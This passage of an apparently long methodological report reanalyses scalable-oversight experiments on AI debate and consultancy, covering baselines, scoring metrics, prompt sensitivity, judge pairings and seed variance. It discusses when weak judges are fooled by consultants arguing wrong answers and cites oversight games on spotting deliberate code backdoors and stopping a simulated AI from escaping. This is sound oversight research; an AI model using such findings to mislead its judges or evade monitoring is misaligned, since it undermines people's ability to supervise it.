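Most of the other conclusions look stronger, although the text gives few exact p-values and the researchers didn't release their code. With 10,000 resamples, the smallest p-value that this test can return is about 0.0002, so a result at that floor would pass even the threshold for all 39 tests. Here is how the main claims stand:

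| Claim | After correction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Debate beats assigned consultancy on hidden-text and closed tasks | Probably survives: the paper reports low p-values and the direction is consistent | High |
| Debate beats the judge alone on hidden-text tasks, except for Gemma 7B | Probably survives: three judges agree and Khan found the same | High |
| Debate beats the judge alone on closed tasks for GPT-3.5 | Fails with four judges | Low |
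| Debate is worse than the judge alone on closed tasks for Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 | Unclear without exact p-values | Moderate |
| Debate beats assigned consultancy on the image task | Unclear: the paper contradicts itself | Low |

The contradiction in the last row is that the main text says consultancy is significantly worse than the other protocols on the image task, but an appendix says the low p-values for debate against consultancy don't extend to that task. With one judge and 128 questions, it would be unwise to rely on this result either way. The first row covers only assigned consultancy. When consultants chose their own answers, judges did better with them than with debate on hidden-text tasks.

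### Five tasks are a sample of five

The researchers compute the error bars for each type of task by pooling the questions from all its tasks and treating them as independent draws from one population. The five closed tasks have 640 questions in total. Pooling is fine for a claim about these five tasks. The bars may be slightly too wide, because they include differences in difficulty between tasks even though the researchers fixed the number of questions from each task in advance.

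For a claim about closed tasks in general, the bars are too narrow, because the relevant sample size is five. Suppose, for illustration, that debate's lead over the judge alone were +10, +7, +4, +1 and −2 points on the five tasks:

| | Average lead | Standard error | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 independent questions | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.96 | +0.5 to +7.5 |
| 5 independent tasks | 4.0 | 2.1 | 2.78 | −1.9 to +9.9 |

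The first row again assumes that the protocols produce different scores on 20% of the questions. The second row uses the spread between the five leads. Its multiplier is larger because five numbers give only a rough estimate of how much tasks vary. The same data would therefore be significant for these tasks but not for tasks in general.

Counting wins across five tasks can't produce a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, even if one method wins on all five. If debate and the judge-alone baseline were equally good, the same one would win every task with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. More questions per task would make each win more certain but wouldn't change that probability.

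The claim that debate beats assigned consultancy has stronger support, because it covers all nine tasks. If debate is ahead on every task, the probability of such a record by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁹, or 0.4%. Two of the tasks use GPQA, and counting them as one raises the probability to 0.8%. This calculation isn't quite fair, since the researchers chose well-known benchmarks rather than drawing tasks at random. But the result supports a claim that extends beyond QuALITY, which Khan's 400 questions couldn't do because they all came from that dataset.

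The main experiment can't support a similar claim about debaters in general, because Gemini Pro 1.5 argued every side of every question.

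## How the baseline and the score change the ranking

Debate's lead over assigned consultancy is the most consistent result so far, with both human and model judges. But Kenton and colleagues admit that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) say more bluntly in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that beating it only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing only one side, which is wrong half the time.

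With a different baseline or a different score, the same transcripts can produce the opposite ranking.

### Letting the adviser choose

*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposes a stronger baseline in which the adviser chooses which answer to argue for. Training rewards the adviser according to how likely the judge thinks that answer is to be correct. If the truth is easier to argue for, even an adviser that wants to deceive the judge gets more reward by being honest. After training, Roger would use whichever answer the adviser picks, without asking the judge.

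Roger argues that open consultancy can sometimes beat debate too. Suppose the evidence is a set of quotations in many languages, and the judge can read only Spanish, but the adviser doesn't know which languages the judge reads. In a debate, the judge can't read most of the quotations and so is right about half the time. An open consultant does best by always arguing for the truth, in case the judge can read the quotation, so it always chooses the right answer.

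The example assumes that training has worked and that true arguments are more convincing on average. One commenter disputed the second assumption, saying they could write plausible arguments both that √3 is rational and that it is irrational. A judge who heard only one argument might accept it, while a judge in a debate could compare the two. Roger forecast a 70% probability that a trained open consultant would beat debate on QuALITY.

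The usual defence of assigned consultancy is that it is a worst case of training on human approval. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way may well be right more than half the time. A researcher who worked on the debate experiments gave Roger a more practical reason for the even split. A judge can score well by simply deferring to a good adviser, so starting every protocol at 50% makes it easier to see how much the judge learns from the protocol itself. The same researcher added that the fair comparison for open consultancy is a debate in which the model also picks its own answer.

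Both baselines are reasonable. Comparing debate with assigned consultancy tests whether an opponent helps the judge tell truth from falsehood, while comparing it with open consultancy tests whether debate is worth using when the adviser is usually right.

Researchers still use both assigned and open consultancy. Rahman and colleagues kept the even split "for a fair comparison", and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also uses assigned consultancy. Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy, as did *Confirmation bias* (2025), which gave people an open consultant either alone or with a further intervention.

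### New results from old transcripts

Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy without generating any new transcripts. They already had two consultancies for each question, one for each answer, and kept the one in which the adviser's assigned answer matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly. For open debate, they only had to label one debater as defending the model's preferred answer. This label didn't change the verdicts, so debate's accuracy stayed the same while consultancy's score changed.

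| Type of task | Adviser chose correctly | Questions with a wrong adviser | Largest margin of error on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 88% | about 46 of 384 | ±14 points |
| Closed | 84% | about 102 of 640 | ±10 points |
| Images | 71% | about 37 of 128 | ±16 points |

The last two columns are this report's calculations.

Judges were very accurate with open consultancy when the adviser was right, and slightly less accurate with open debate. When the adviser was wrong, they did poorly with open consultancy and much better with open debate. The paper charts these accuracies but doesn't print the figures, and given the margins above, the exact heights of the bars for wrong advisers probably don't mean much.

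Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the cases where the adviser was right and those where it was wrong, and the adviser was right on most questions. Open consultancy therefore beat debate on hidden-text tasks. On closed tasks, open consultancy and debate were about level for the strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, and open consultancy was ahead for the weaker judges. When the experimenters assigned the answers, debate had beaten consultancy on both types of task.

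The results depended heavily on how the transcripts were filtered. After a reader questioned the first published version, the researchers found that their code had selected transcripts using the weak judge's answer instead of the adviser's. Fixing this raised the accuracy of weak judges with open consultancy to roughly the stronger model's accuracy on its own.

That is about as high as this kind of judge can go. Kenton and colleagues summarise their results by saying that the judge was equally convinced by right and wrong consultants. Suppose the adviser is right a share a of the time, and the judge agrees with it a share w of the time regardless. Then

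accuracy = a × w + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

If an adviser is right more than half the time, a judge who can't tell the adviser's right answers from the wrong ones scores highest by accepting them all. With an adviser who is right 88% of the time, such a judge who agrees 95% of the time scores 84%. That looks accurate, but it is four points below the adviser's own score, so the judge adds nothing.

The judges also didn't know how often the consultant was right. Their instructions said only that the consultant would argue for the correct or the incorrect answer, which would fit a consultant who is right half the time. A judge who knew the consultant was right 88% of the time would presumably agree more often, score higher and catch fewer mistakes.

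### From 50% to 90%

Michael and colleagues' experiment with human advisers provides numbers for an example. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and consultants arguing for a wrong answer fooled them 40% of the time. If exactly half the consultants argued for the right answer, judges must have been right 88% of the time with those, since the average of 88% and 60% is 74%. For a consultant who is right a share a of the time,

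consultancy accuracy = 0.88 × a + 0.60 × (1 − a) = 0.60 + 0.28 × a

Debate stays at 84%, because the judge always hears both answers.

| Adviser is right | Consultancy | Debate | Better protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74.0% | 84% | debate |
| 70% | 79.6% | 84% | debate |
| 84% | 83.5% | 84% | debate, barely |
| 88% | 84.6% | 84% | consultancy, barely |
| 90% | 85.2% | 84% | consultancy |

The ranking reverses when the adviser is right about 86% of the time, which is between Kenton and colleagues' figures for closed and hidden-text tasks. The one-point lead at 90% is far too small to establish with a few hundred sessions. The example also holds the judges' behaviour fixed, which is unrealistic. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse when a wrong adviser had chosen its answer than when it had been assigned one, probably because models make their mistakes on harder questions.

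Accuracy also counts two kinds of error as equally bad. Here are the errors in 1,000 questions with an adviser who is right on 900 of them, assuming that debate is equally accurate on all of them:

| | Accepts the adviser's wrong answer | Rejects the adviser's right answer | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Consultancy | 40 | 108 | 148 |
| Debate | 16 | 144 | 160 |

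Debate has the most errors in total but the fewest accepted mistakes. Accepted mistakes are probably worse if the judge's verdicts will train the adviser. Elasky and colleagues point out that rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model that bad reasoning is fine, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. By that standard, debate is still the best of the three at 90%, despite having the lowest accuracy.

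### Confidence and easy agreement

Judge accuracy also doesn't measure how sure the judge was. Michael and colleagues gave their judges a log score, the logarithm of the probability placed on the right answer, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A judge who is right on 80% of questions but always 99% sure has better accuracy than one who is right on 75% and always 75% sure, but a worse average log score (−1.34 versus −0.81 in base 2). The first judge would have scored higher, at −1, by answering "50–50" every time.

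Michael and colleagues' four conditions keep the same order under the log score, but debate's advantage looks much larger. The judge gained 0.09 bits of information per round from human debates and 0.01 from human consultancies.

Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1, which stops a judge from scoring well just by agreeing. For each of the judge's two possible verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect",

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

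and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 values. Suppose the proposer gets 80 of 100 questions right:

| | Always agrees | Checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80 | 64 |
| Right answers rejected | 0 | 16 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 6 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 14 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 78% |
| F1 for "correct" | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| F1 for "incorrect" | 0 | 0.56 |
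| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.71 |

The judge who always agrees scores 2 points higher than the other judge on accuracy but 26 points lower on macro-F1. Macro-F1 gives the more sensible ranking here, because a judge who always agrees provides no supervision.

Macro-F1 still depends on how good the proposer is. If the second judge still accepts 80% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, its macro-F1 is 0.75 with a proposer that is right half the time and 0.57 with one that is right 95% of the time. Comparing macro-F1 across datasets or proposers is therefore risky. Elasky and colleagues avoid this problem within each model pairing by having the judge assess the same answers under every protocol.

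A gain in macro-F1 also differs from a gain in accuracy. Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points on the three pairings where it helped under the main prompt. Most of this came from the F1 for "incorrect", which rose by 21 to 25 points, while the F1 for "correct" rose by 4 to 7.

### Scoring the adviser

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues score the adviser instead of the judge. They run the protocol twice on each question, once with the model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Let T be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer in the first run, and F the probability that the judge gives to the false answer in the second. Then

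agent score difference = log T − log F

If T is 0.8 and F is 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. T and F don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. If a judge believes every adviser, T and F are both 1 and the difference is zero, however often the adviser would have told the truth. This is an advantage over open consultancy, where a good score may only mean that today's models are mostly honest.

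The researchers tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and the advisers were two Claude models, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3. To avoid infinite values when a probability is zero, they replaced the logarithms with Brier scores, which use squared errors. Their printed formula for this version simplifies to 2 × (T − F), by this report's algebra.

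With that formula, the agent score difference isn't as new as it looks. If the adviser argues for each answer half the time, the judge's average probability on the right answer is ½ × (T + 1 − F), which equals one half plus a quarter of the agent score difference. The Brier version therefore ranks protocols exactly as the 50–50 average in assigned consultancy does, if that average uses the judge's probabilities instead of verdicts. The last column below makes the conversion:

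| Protocol | Agent score difference | Average probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 81% |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 | 81% |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |

The log and Brier versions can also rank judges differently. Suppose a trusting judge has T = 0.95 and F = 0.75, and a suspicious one has T = 0.40 and F = 0.25. The suspicious judge scores higher on the log version, 0.47 to 0.24, but the trusting judge scores higher on the Brier version, 0.40 to 0.30.

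Debate's lead over consultancy is very large, but its lead over the judge alone is only 3 to 5 points on the converted scale. With 100 questions and verdicts that differ on a fifth of them, the minimum detectable effect for accuracy is about 12 points. Probabilities are less noisy than verdicts, but the lead over the judge alone could still easily be chance.

The researchers conclude that questioning a consultant makes the judge easier to manipulate, since the judge did much better after reading a single argument. This may be true, but the two protocols also used different prompts. The consultant's instructions said that it didn't matter whether its answer or arguments were correct, and that its only goal was to convince the judge. The adviser who wrote a single argument had the debaters' prompt, which told it to expect an opponent.

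Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge the method's other limits. It needs questions with known answers, and it assumes that a model told to lie does so about as well as one that lies without being told to. It also averages over questions, so a protocol could score well even if it occasionally rewards a disastrous lie.

### Choosing after seeing the results

These choices give researchers several chances to find a significant result. Suppose two protocols are equally good and a team compares them using four scores. If the scores were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 19%. Scores from the same verdicts are closely related, so the real figure is lower. If every pair of test statistics has a correlation of 0.8, it is about 11% (this report's calculation), still more than double the nominal 5%.

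This can happen without dishonesty. A team may look at accuracy, find nothing, realise that its judges agree too easily, and switch to macro-F1 for good reasons. If accuracy had shown a clear gain, the team might never have looked for a problem. The choice of score can decide whether a result is significant. In a side experiment by Elasky and colleagues, a second consultant made a small judge worse, with p = 0.003 on macro-F1 but p = 0.087 on accuracy. Their argument for macro-F1 doesn't depend on how the results came out, but readers can't tell from it when the team chose that score.

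Choosing the baseline after seeing the results causes a different problem, because debate's true ranking can depend on the baseline. Debate may in fact beat assigned consultancy but lose to open consultancy. If a team runs both comparisons and reports only the first, the published result is true and no correction for multiple tests would remove it, but it would still mislead readers about whether to use debate.

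## Changing the prompt, the judge or the model pairing

Few debate experiments report the same comparison under a second prompt, but Elasky and colleagues do. They compared debate with open consultancy, the tougher baseline, on five model pairings, and on one pairing they also changed the judge's prompt and the judge itself. Their results show how much the gap between debate and open consultancy can change when the questions stay the same.

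### Three gains and two nulls

The protocol is proposer-critic debate between two copies of the same model. After the critic takes its position, the two models give two rounds of simultaneous speeches. In open consultancy, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic. The judge sees the problem and the full solution.

The tasks are 976 competitive programming problems from a dataset called CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. Gains are in points of macro-F1, the score that gives no credit for simply agreeing:

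| Task | Stronger model / judge | Solve rates alone | Gain from debate (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | <0.001 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | <0.001 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 0.003 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 0.23 |
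| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 0.93 |

The intervals come from a paired bootstrap, because macro-F1 isn't a plain average and has no simple formula for its standard error. A computer draws 976 problems at random from the original 976, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates the difference between the two protocols' scores on that draw. After 10,000 draws, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. Like the usual error bar, it doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of models and prompts.

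The paper contains about 30 such contrasts. Elasky and colleagues divide them into families, don't correct across the families, and suggest Holm's correction for the five in the table. The Opus result's p-value of 0.003 is the third smallest of the five and is well below its Holm threshold of 0.05/3, or 0.017. If all 30 contrasts were treated as one family, the result would miss the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0017 and only just pass Holm's, which is about 0.0033 by this report's count of the published p-values. The family of five seems right, since those contrasts all address the same question.

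For the two null results, the researchers calculated the smallest effects they could have detected. The standard errors are about 1.2 and 1.7 points, and multiplying them by 2.8 gives minimum detectable effects of 3.3 and 4.6 points. The researchers therefore read the nulls as "no gain larger than about 3 to 5 points", which is much more useful than "not significant". The intervals in the table are an even more direct guide, and have upper limits of 3.7 and 3.1 points.

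The gains for the larger Qwen pairing and for gpt-oss differ by 12.6 points on the same kind of problem, with a standard error of 2.2 (this report's calculation), which confirms that the pairings differ.

For a claim about pairings in general, the sample size is five. The average gain is 9.0 points, and the spread between pairings gives an interval from −0.6 to +18.5 (this report's calculation, which is rough because the gains fall into two clumps). Five overstates the sample size, because Qwen3.5-35B is the judge in one pairing and the debater in another, and only four companies made the models.

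Debate did much worse in an earlier experiment on a different dataset. In a preprint from February 2026, two of the same researchers found that judges accepted 90% of wrong programs after a debate and 30% when they saw only the program. They blamed faulty tests in the dataset, BigCodeBench, and a later review with language models flagged problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One test required three files with identical names in one folder. If a correct program fails a faulty test, a judge persuaded by a good argument for the program is marked wrong. These faults are a good reason to drop the dataset, but the researchers looked for them only because debate had done badly.

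### One comparison, four answers

For the larger Qwen pairing on code, Elasky and colleagues kept every transcript and reran only the judge, with a simpler prompt, a stronger judge, or both:

| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gap | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 | <0.001 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 | <0.001 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 | 0.008 |
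| Qwen3.5-122B | simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 | 0.12 |

The standard error of the 14-point gap is about 1.9 points. Changing the prompt moved the gap by 6.7 points, 3.5 times the standard error, and changing the judge moved it by 10.7 points, 5.6 times the standard error. Chance doesn't explain either shift. The standard errors of the shifts would be only about 2.4 and 2.3 points even if the rows came from separate samples, which would make the shifts noisier than they are (this report's calculation). The published interval for the first row, 10.5 to 17.8, contains none of the other three gaps.

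Consultancy scores range over 13 points, while debate scores stay within 1.4. The original prompt told the judge to trace an example through the code, to treat the proposer's defence as biased, to name a failing input before rejecting a solution, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. The researchers removed these instructions because the judge sometimes invented bugs in programs that the proposer and critic had both correctly approved. In one case, it described how the program would overwrite the last item of a list, although the line above prevented this. The researchers expected the simpler prompt to improve debate, but it raised consultancy by 8 points instead. About half of the original gap between the two therefore arose because the original prompt lowered the consultancy baseline.

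Changing the prompt shifted the stronger judge's gap by only 1.4 points, compared with 6.7 for the weaker judge. To capture this, the additive model from the start of this report would need a term for the interaction between prompt and judge. The stronger judge is also the same model as the debaters, so the last two rows show what happens to debate's advantage when the judge is as strong as the debaters. They don't test weak supervision of a strong model.

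Elasky and colleagues recommend 7.3 points as the prompt-robust estimate for this pairing. It is a better estimate than 14, but two prompts are a small sample. They didn't run a simpler prompt on the puzzle pairings, so the gains of 14.0 and 15.7 there could shrink or grow with one.

The same edit had the opposite effect on gpt-oss-20B. Its score fell by 2.4 points with consultancy and 5.5 with debate, which changed the gap between debate and consultancy from +1.4 to −1.6 points. Neither gap was significant. The scores fell partly because the deleted instructions had also kept this judge's output in the right format. Without them, the share of debate verdicts that the software could read fell from over 99% to 87%.

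### Rewording elsewhere

Studies of model judges outside debate suggest that some sensitivity to wording is normal, but they disagree about how much. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judge models 880 items under two instructions with the same meaning, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated the identical instruction to subtract verdict changes unrelated to wording.

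| The judge has to | Agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|
| rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| say whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| pick the response that people preferred | 4.5 points |
| pick the more relevant passage | 3.4 points |

Only the first two losses clearly exceed the researchers' 2-point threshold for a meaningful effect when models are clustered by the company that trained them and Holm's correction is applied across the four tasks. All four would have passed if the 25 models had counted as independent, but seven come from one company. A study with five pairings faces the same problem with far less data.

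Marking a solution right or wrong is most like the true-or-false task, so a loss of around 6 points is perhaps the best guide for a debate judge. That figure measures changed verdicts, not lost accuracy, and changes in opposite directions cancel. Elasky and colleagues found larger shifts, which isn't surprising because they removed instructions instead of swapping synonyms.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that an equivalent prompt reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, which came from ten questions with two judges each. Even if all 20 were independent, the 95% interval for the reversal rate would run from 9% to 49% (this report's calculation).

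By contrast, *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes the effect of a slight prompt change as minimal. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, agreement or disagreement with the human score stayed the same on 439 of 495 items and changed on the other 56, or 11%. Accuracy could therefore have moved by anything from zero, if the changes were evenly split between gains and losses of agreement, to 11 points, if they all went one way. Eleven points is about the gap between debate and assigned consultancy in the human studies.

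Measuring prompt sensitivity requires repeating calls with the same prompt as well as varying the prompt. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of wording from the randomness between calls, and in one comparison this reverses which of two judges looks more sensitive. Randomness between calls can't explain the shifts in the Qwen results, because the bootstrap standard errors already include it.

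### A second adviser and a second round

Debate gives the judge two speakers, so it might help simply because it uses more compute. To check this, Elasky and colleagues ran double consultancy, in which two consultants independently solve the problem and defend their own solutions, and the judge marks each solution. Adding the second consultant raised the score by 2.1 points on the larger Qwen pairing, with an interval from −1.5 to +5.6, and lowered it by a significant 5.6 points on the smaller pairing.

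The upper limit of 5.6 points is far below debate's 14-point gain under the original prompt, so extra advice doesn't explain that gain. The limit is closer to the 7.3-point gap under the simpler prompt, but nobody has run double consultancy with that prompt. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and it doesn't cover the puzzles.

They also cut the debate short after the critic's first message. On the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's verdict matched the full-debate verdict on 94% to 99% of tasks. This null result is unusually informative because so few verdicts changed. For the larger Qwen pairing, 36 of 976 verdicts differed, and the error rate was 0.8 points higher with the full debate (±1.2). For Opus, 7 of 119 differed, and the margin is ±4.4 points. Both margins are this report's calculations.

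Later rounds of debate didn't measurably help model judges in the experiments by Khan's and Kenton's teams either. Three teams with different models, tasks and prompts have now failed to find a benefit from rebuttals, which makes this one of the better-replicated results in the field. Skipping rebuttals also saves money. For the larger Qwen pairing, a single critique and a verdict cost about 2 cents per task, while a full debate cost about 6. None of these experiments tested whether rebuttals would help if models were trained on them.

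### A rule drawn from five pairings

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them.

Two transcripts illustrate the second condition. In one problem, a program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total for n nodes is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program only rejected totals below n. Judging alone, Qwen3.5-35B traced the sample inputs and approved the program. After the critic mentioned the bound, the judge rederived it, tried three nodes with a total of 3, and rejected the program. In the other transcript, the critic correctly warned that a program failed on an input of zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, replied with a table listing a special case for zero that the program didn't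 contain, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

The published error rates let us compare the conditions with the gains. The table gives the critic's advantage, calculated for this report as the critic's macro-F1 minus that of a judge who sees only the solution. "Checking" is the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own verification.

| Pairing | Critic's advantage | Gain from one critique | Gain from full debate | Checking, consultancy → debate |
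|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | +19 | +18.5 | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | +16 | +17.7 | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | +12 | +14.0 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | +1 | +2.3 | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | −6 | −1.6 | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |

Ranking the pairings by the critic's advantage gives the same order as ranking them by the gain from one critique, but this match is nearly automatic. The advantage is the critic's score minus the unaided judge's score, and the gain is the assisted judge's score minus that same unaided score, so a judge who does badly alone raises both. On the three pairings where debate helped, the assisted judge also finished within 3 points of the critic, so the two differences had to be similar. For full debate, which has a different baseline, the rankings don't match within either group.

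The critic's advantage also depends on the judge's prompt. With the original prompt, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, scored 6 points higher than its critic. The paper calls the critic's advantage slightly negative, but the gap is too large to be noise over 982 tasks. With the simpler prompt, the judge's score fell to 72.3, about a point below the critic's, but debate still didn't help.

Five pairings are weak evidence for any rule. A characteristic unrelated to debate would have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successful pairings above the other two. The paper considers at least four candidates: the judge's general ability, the gap between a model's skill at checking and at solving, the critic's advantage, and the judge's checking. If all four were irrelevant and independent, the chance that at least one fitted would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Elasky and colleagues describe the rule as a hypothesis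 supported within their own set of pairings, and say they can't cleanly separate it from differences in general capability.

The checking rates are weaker evidence than the scores. Claude Opus labelled the transcripts, no person checked its labels, and each code cell had between 51 and 89 transcripts. The fall from 82% to 31% is much too big to be sampling error, but it could still reflect how the labelling prompt defines verification.

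After feedback that their first summary undersold the results, Elasky and colleagues added one to a forum post about the paper, stating that debate helped "when the weak judge was above a capabilities threshold". This is a stronger claim than the paper's, which is that raw judge capability does not predict which pairings gain. A threshold does fit the code pairings, where the judge that gained solves 65% of problems alone and the other two solve 59% and 52%, but that is only one judge against two. The two puzzle judges solve 13% and 29% of a different test, so their scores are little help in placing them on the same scale. Replacing the 35B judge with a more capable one also cut debate's gain from 14.0 points to 3.3. Perhaps a judge can be too weak to use a critic or too strong to need one, but five pairings are too few to locate either limit, so the paper's wording is safer.

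A proper test would take new pairings, measure the critic's advantage on one set of tasks, publish a predicted gain, and then measure the gain on other tasks. Using separate tasks would stop a chance dip in the judge's solo score from inflating both the advantage and the gain. Including critics with a reason to mislead would also help. In these experiments the critic's advantage came from being right, so a judge who copied it did well. Copying is a poor strategy when the critic can't be trusted, which is the case scalable oversight is meant to handle.

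### Which judges the new protocol helps

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* makes the opposite claim about judges, that its new protocol beats debate when the judge is weak and loses to debate when the judge is stronger. In this protocol, two advisers who disagree look for the crux of their disagreement, and either may adopt the other's answer. The judge gives a verdict after at most five turns. The experiment uses 620 questions on which exactly one adviser was right at first.

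The protocol's wins in 10 of 12 conditions come from two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. For one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers added GPT-4 as a third judge. They ranked the three judges on each dataset by how well they did alone, and then averaged the new protocol's lead over debate at each rank:

| Judge's rank | Average lead over debate |
|---|---|
| weakest | +6.3 |
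| middle | −3.7 |
| strongest | −2.8 |

These three numbers average to about zero. The six published results for this pair with the two weaker judges average +4.3, so the three results with GPT-4 must average roughly −9 (this report's inference, assuming each dataset counts equally). Adding GPT-4 as a judge therefore eliminated the new protocol's average lead for this pair of advisers.

The paper gives no confidence intervals for the averages. If the two protocols lead to different results on 40% of questions, each average has a margin of about ±7 points, and none of the three is clearly different from zero (this report's calculation). The ranking of judges is also uncertain. On one dataset, GPT-4o-mini counts as weaker than Gemma-3-4B because it answered 31 of 126 questions correctly and Gemma-3-4B answered 33.

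The analysis leaves out the second pair of advisers, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, because judge ability didn't vary significantly there. But those results show that a judge's solo accuracy can't fully explain the size of the new protocol's lead. On the same science dataset, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B both scored 22.8% alone, yet the protocol led by 8.0 points with GPT-4o-mini and by 27.5 with Gemma-3-4B.

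The choice of judge hardly affects the new protocol's results, because the advisers agreed on at least 96% of questions and, in the main experiments, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Its lead over debate therefore varies between judges mostly because debate scores vary. In the Qwen results, by contrast, debate scores stayed steady and the baseline changed.

Judges did remarkably badly with debate here, averaging 49.2% when a coin flip between the two advisers, one right and one wrong, would score 50%. When the researchers rebalanced the questions so that each adviser was right about half the time, judges averaged 42% with debate and 59% with the new protocol (this report's averages), and the new protocol was ahead in 11 of 12 conditions. The rebalancing rules out the explanation that one adviser was simply better. But when judges score well below a coin flip, the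 debate's prompts or answer format may be faulty, and a comparison with a badly set up debate is weak evidence about debate in general.

Double consultancy also beat debate, averaging 57.0% and scoring higher in 8 of the 12 conditions. The paper says that the interactive protocols generally outperform double consultancy, which is true of the new protocol but not of debate. These results are compatible with the second consultant's weak results in the Qwen experiments because the judge's task was different. In those experiments the judge marked each solution separately, while here it chose between two answers, one of which was always right.

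### Four games with different odds

Testing many pairings would remove some of these doubts. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) pitted language models of varying ability against each other in four games, with one side as overseer and the other trying to defeat oversight. In the debate game, the overseer is the judge and wins by picking the right answer. Judges did better as their general ability rose, while debaters' success stayed flat. This held on three question sets, including QuALITY, but on a fourth, BoolQ, judges' results were mostly flat too.

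From the fitted trends, the researchers estimated how often oversight would succeed against a much stronger system, 400 rating points above the overseer. Their estimates allow for a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | pick the correct one of two answers | 51.7% |
| Mafia | identify a hidden saboteur through discussion | 13.5% |
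| Backdoor Code | spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Elasky and colleagues cite this as evidence that debate had the highest success rate among the protocols tested, but the table can't be used to rank them because each protocol had its own task and its own way of winning. Engels and colleagues point out that a judge who guesses wins half of all debates, while random players almost never win the other games. If success is measured as the share of the distance from random to perfect play, debate's 51.7% becomes about 3%, and debate drops from first to last (this report's calculation).

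## Training experiments and variation between random seeds

Most of the experiments so far prompted already trained models to debate, advise or criticise. Several teams have trained models to do these things, so their results also depend on chance in the training.

### One run is one observation

The seed of a training run affects the starting values of any new weights, the order in which the model sees the questions, and the text it samples. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Because the model learns from its own attempts, small differences between runs can grow. If a critic happens to win early by writing in bold, it will use bold more often, which gives training more bold text to reward. In another run, the critic might never discover that bold text helps. Two runs with identical data and settings can therefore produce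 different policies, or learned ways of behaving.

Testing a trained model on more questions measures that model more precisely, but it doesn't show what a second training run would have produced. The sample size for a claim about a training method is therefore the number of training runs.

Suppose, for illustration, that reruns of a method differ with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that models trained by two different methods get different results on 20% of the questions. With n questions and k runs per method, the standard error of the gap between the methods is about

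√(0.20/n + 2 × 0.015²/k)

An error bar that ignores seeds contains only the first term. The last column of the table shows how often two equally good methods would appear to differ significantly as a result:

| Questions | Runs per method | Standard error without seeds | Actual standard error | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 18% |
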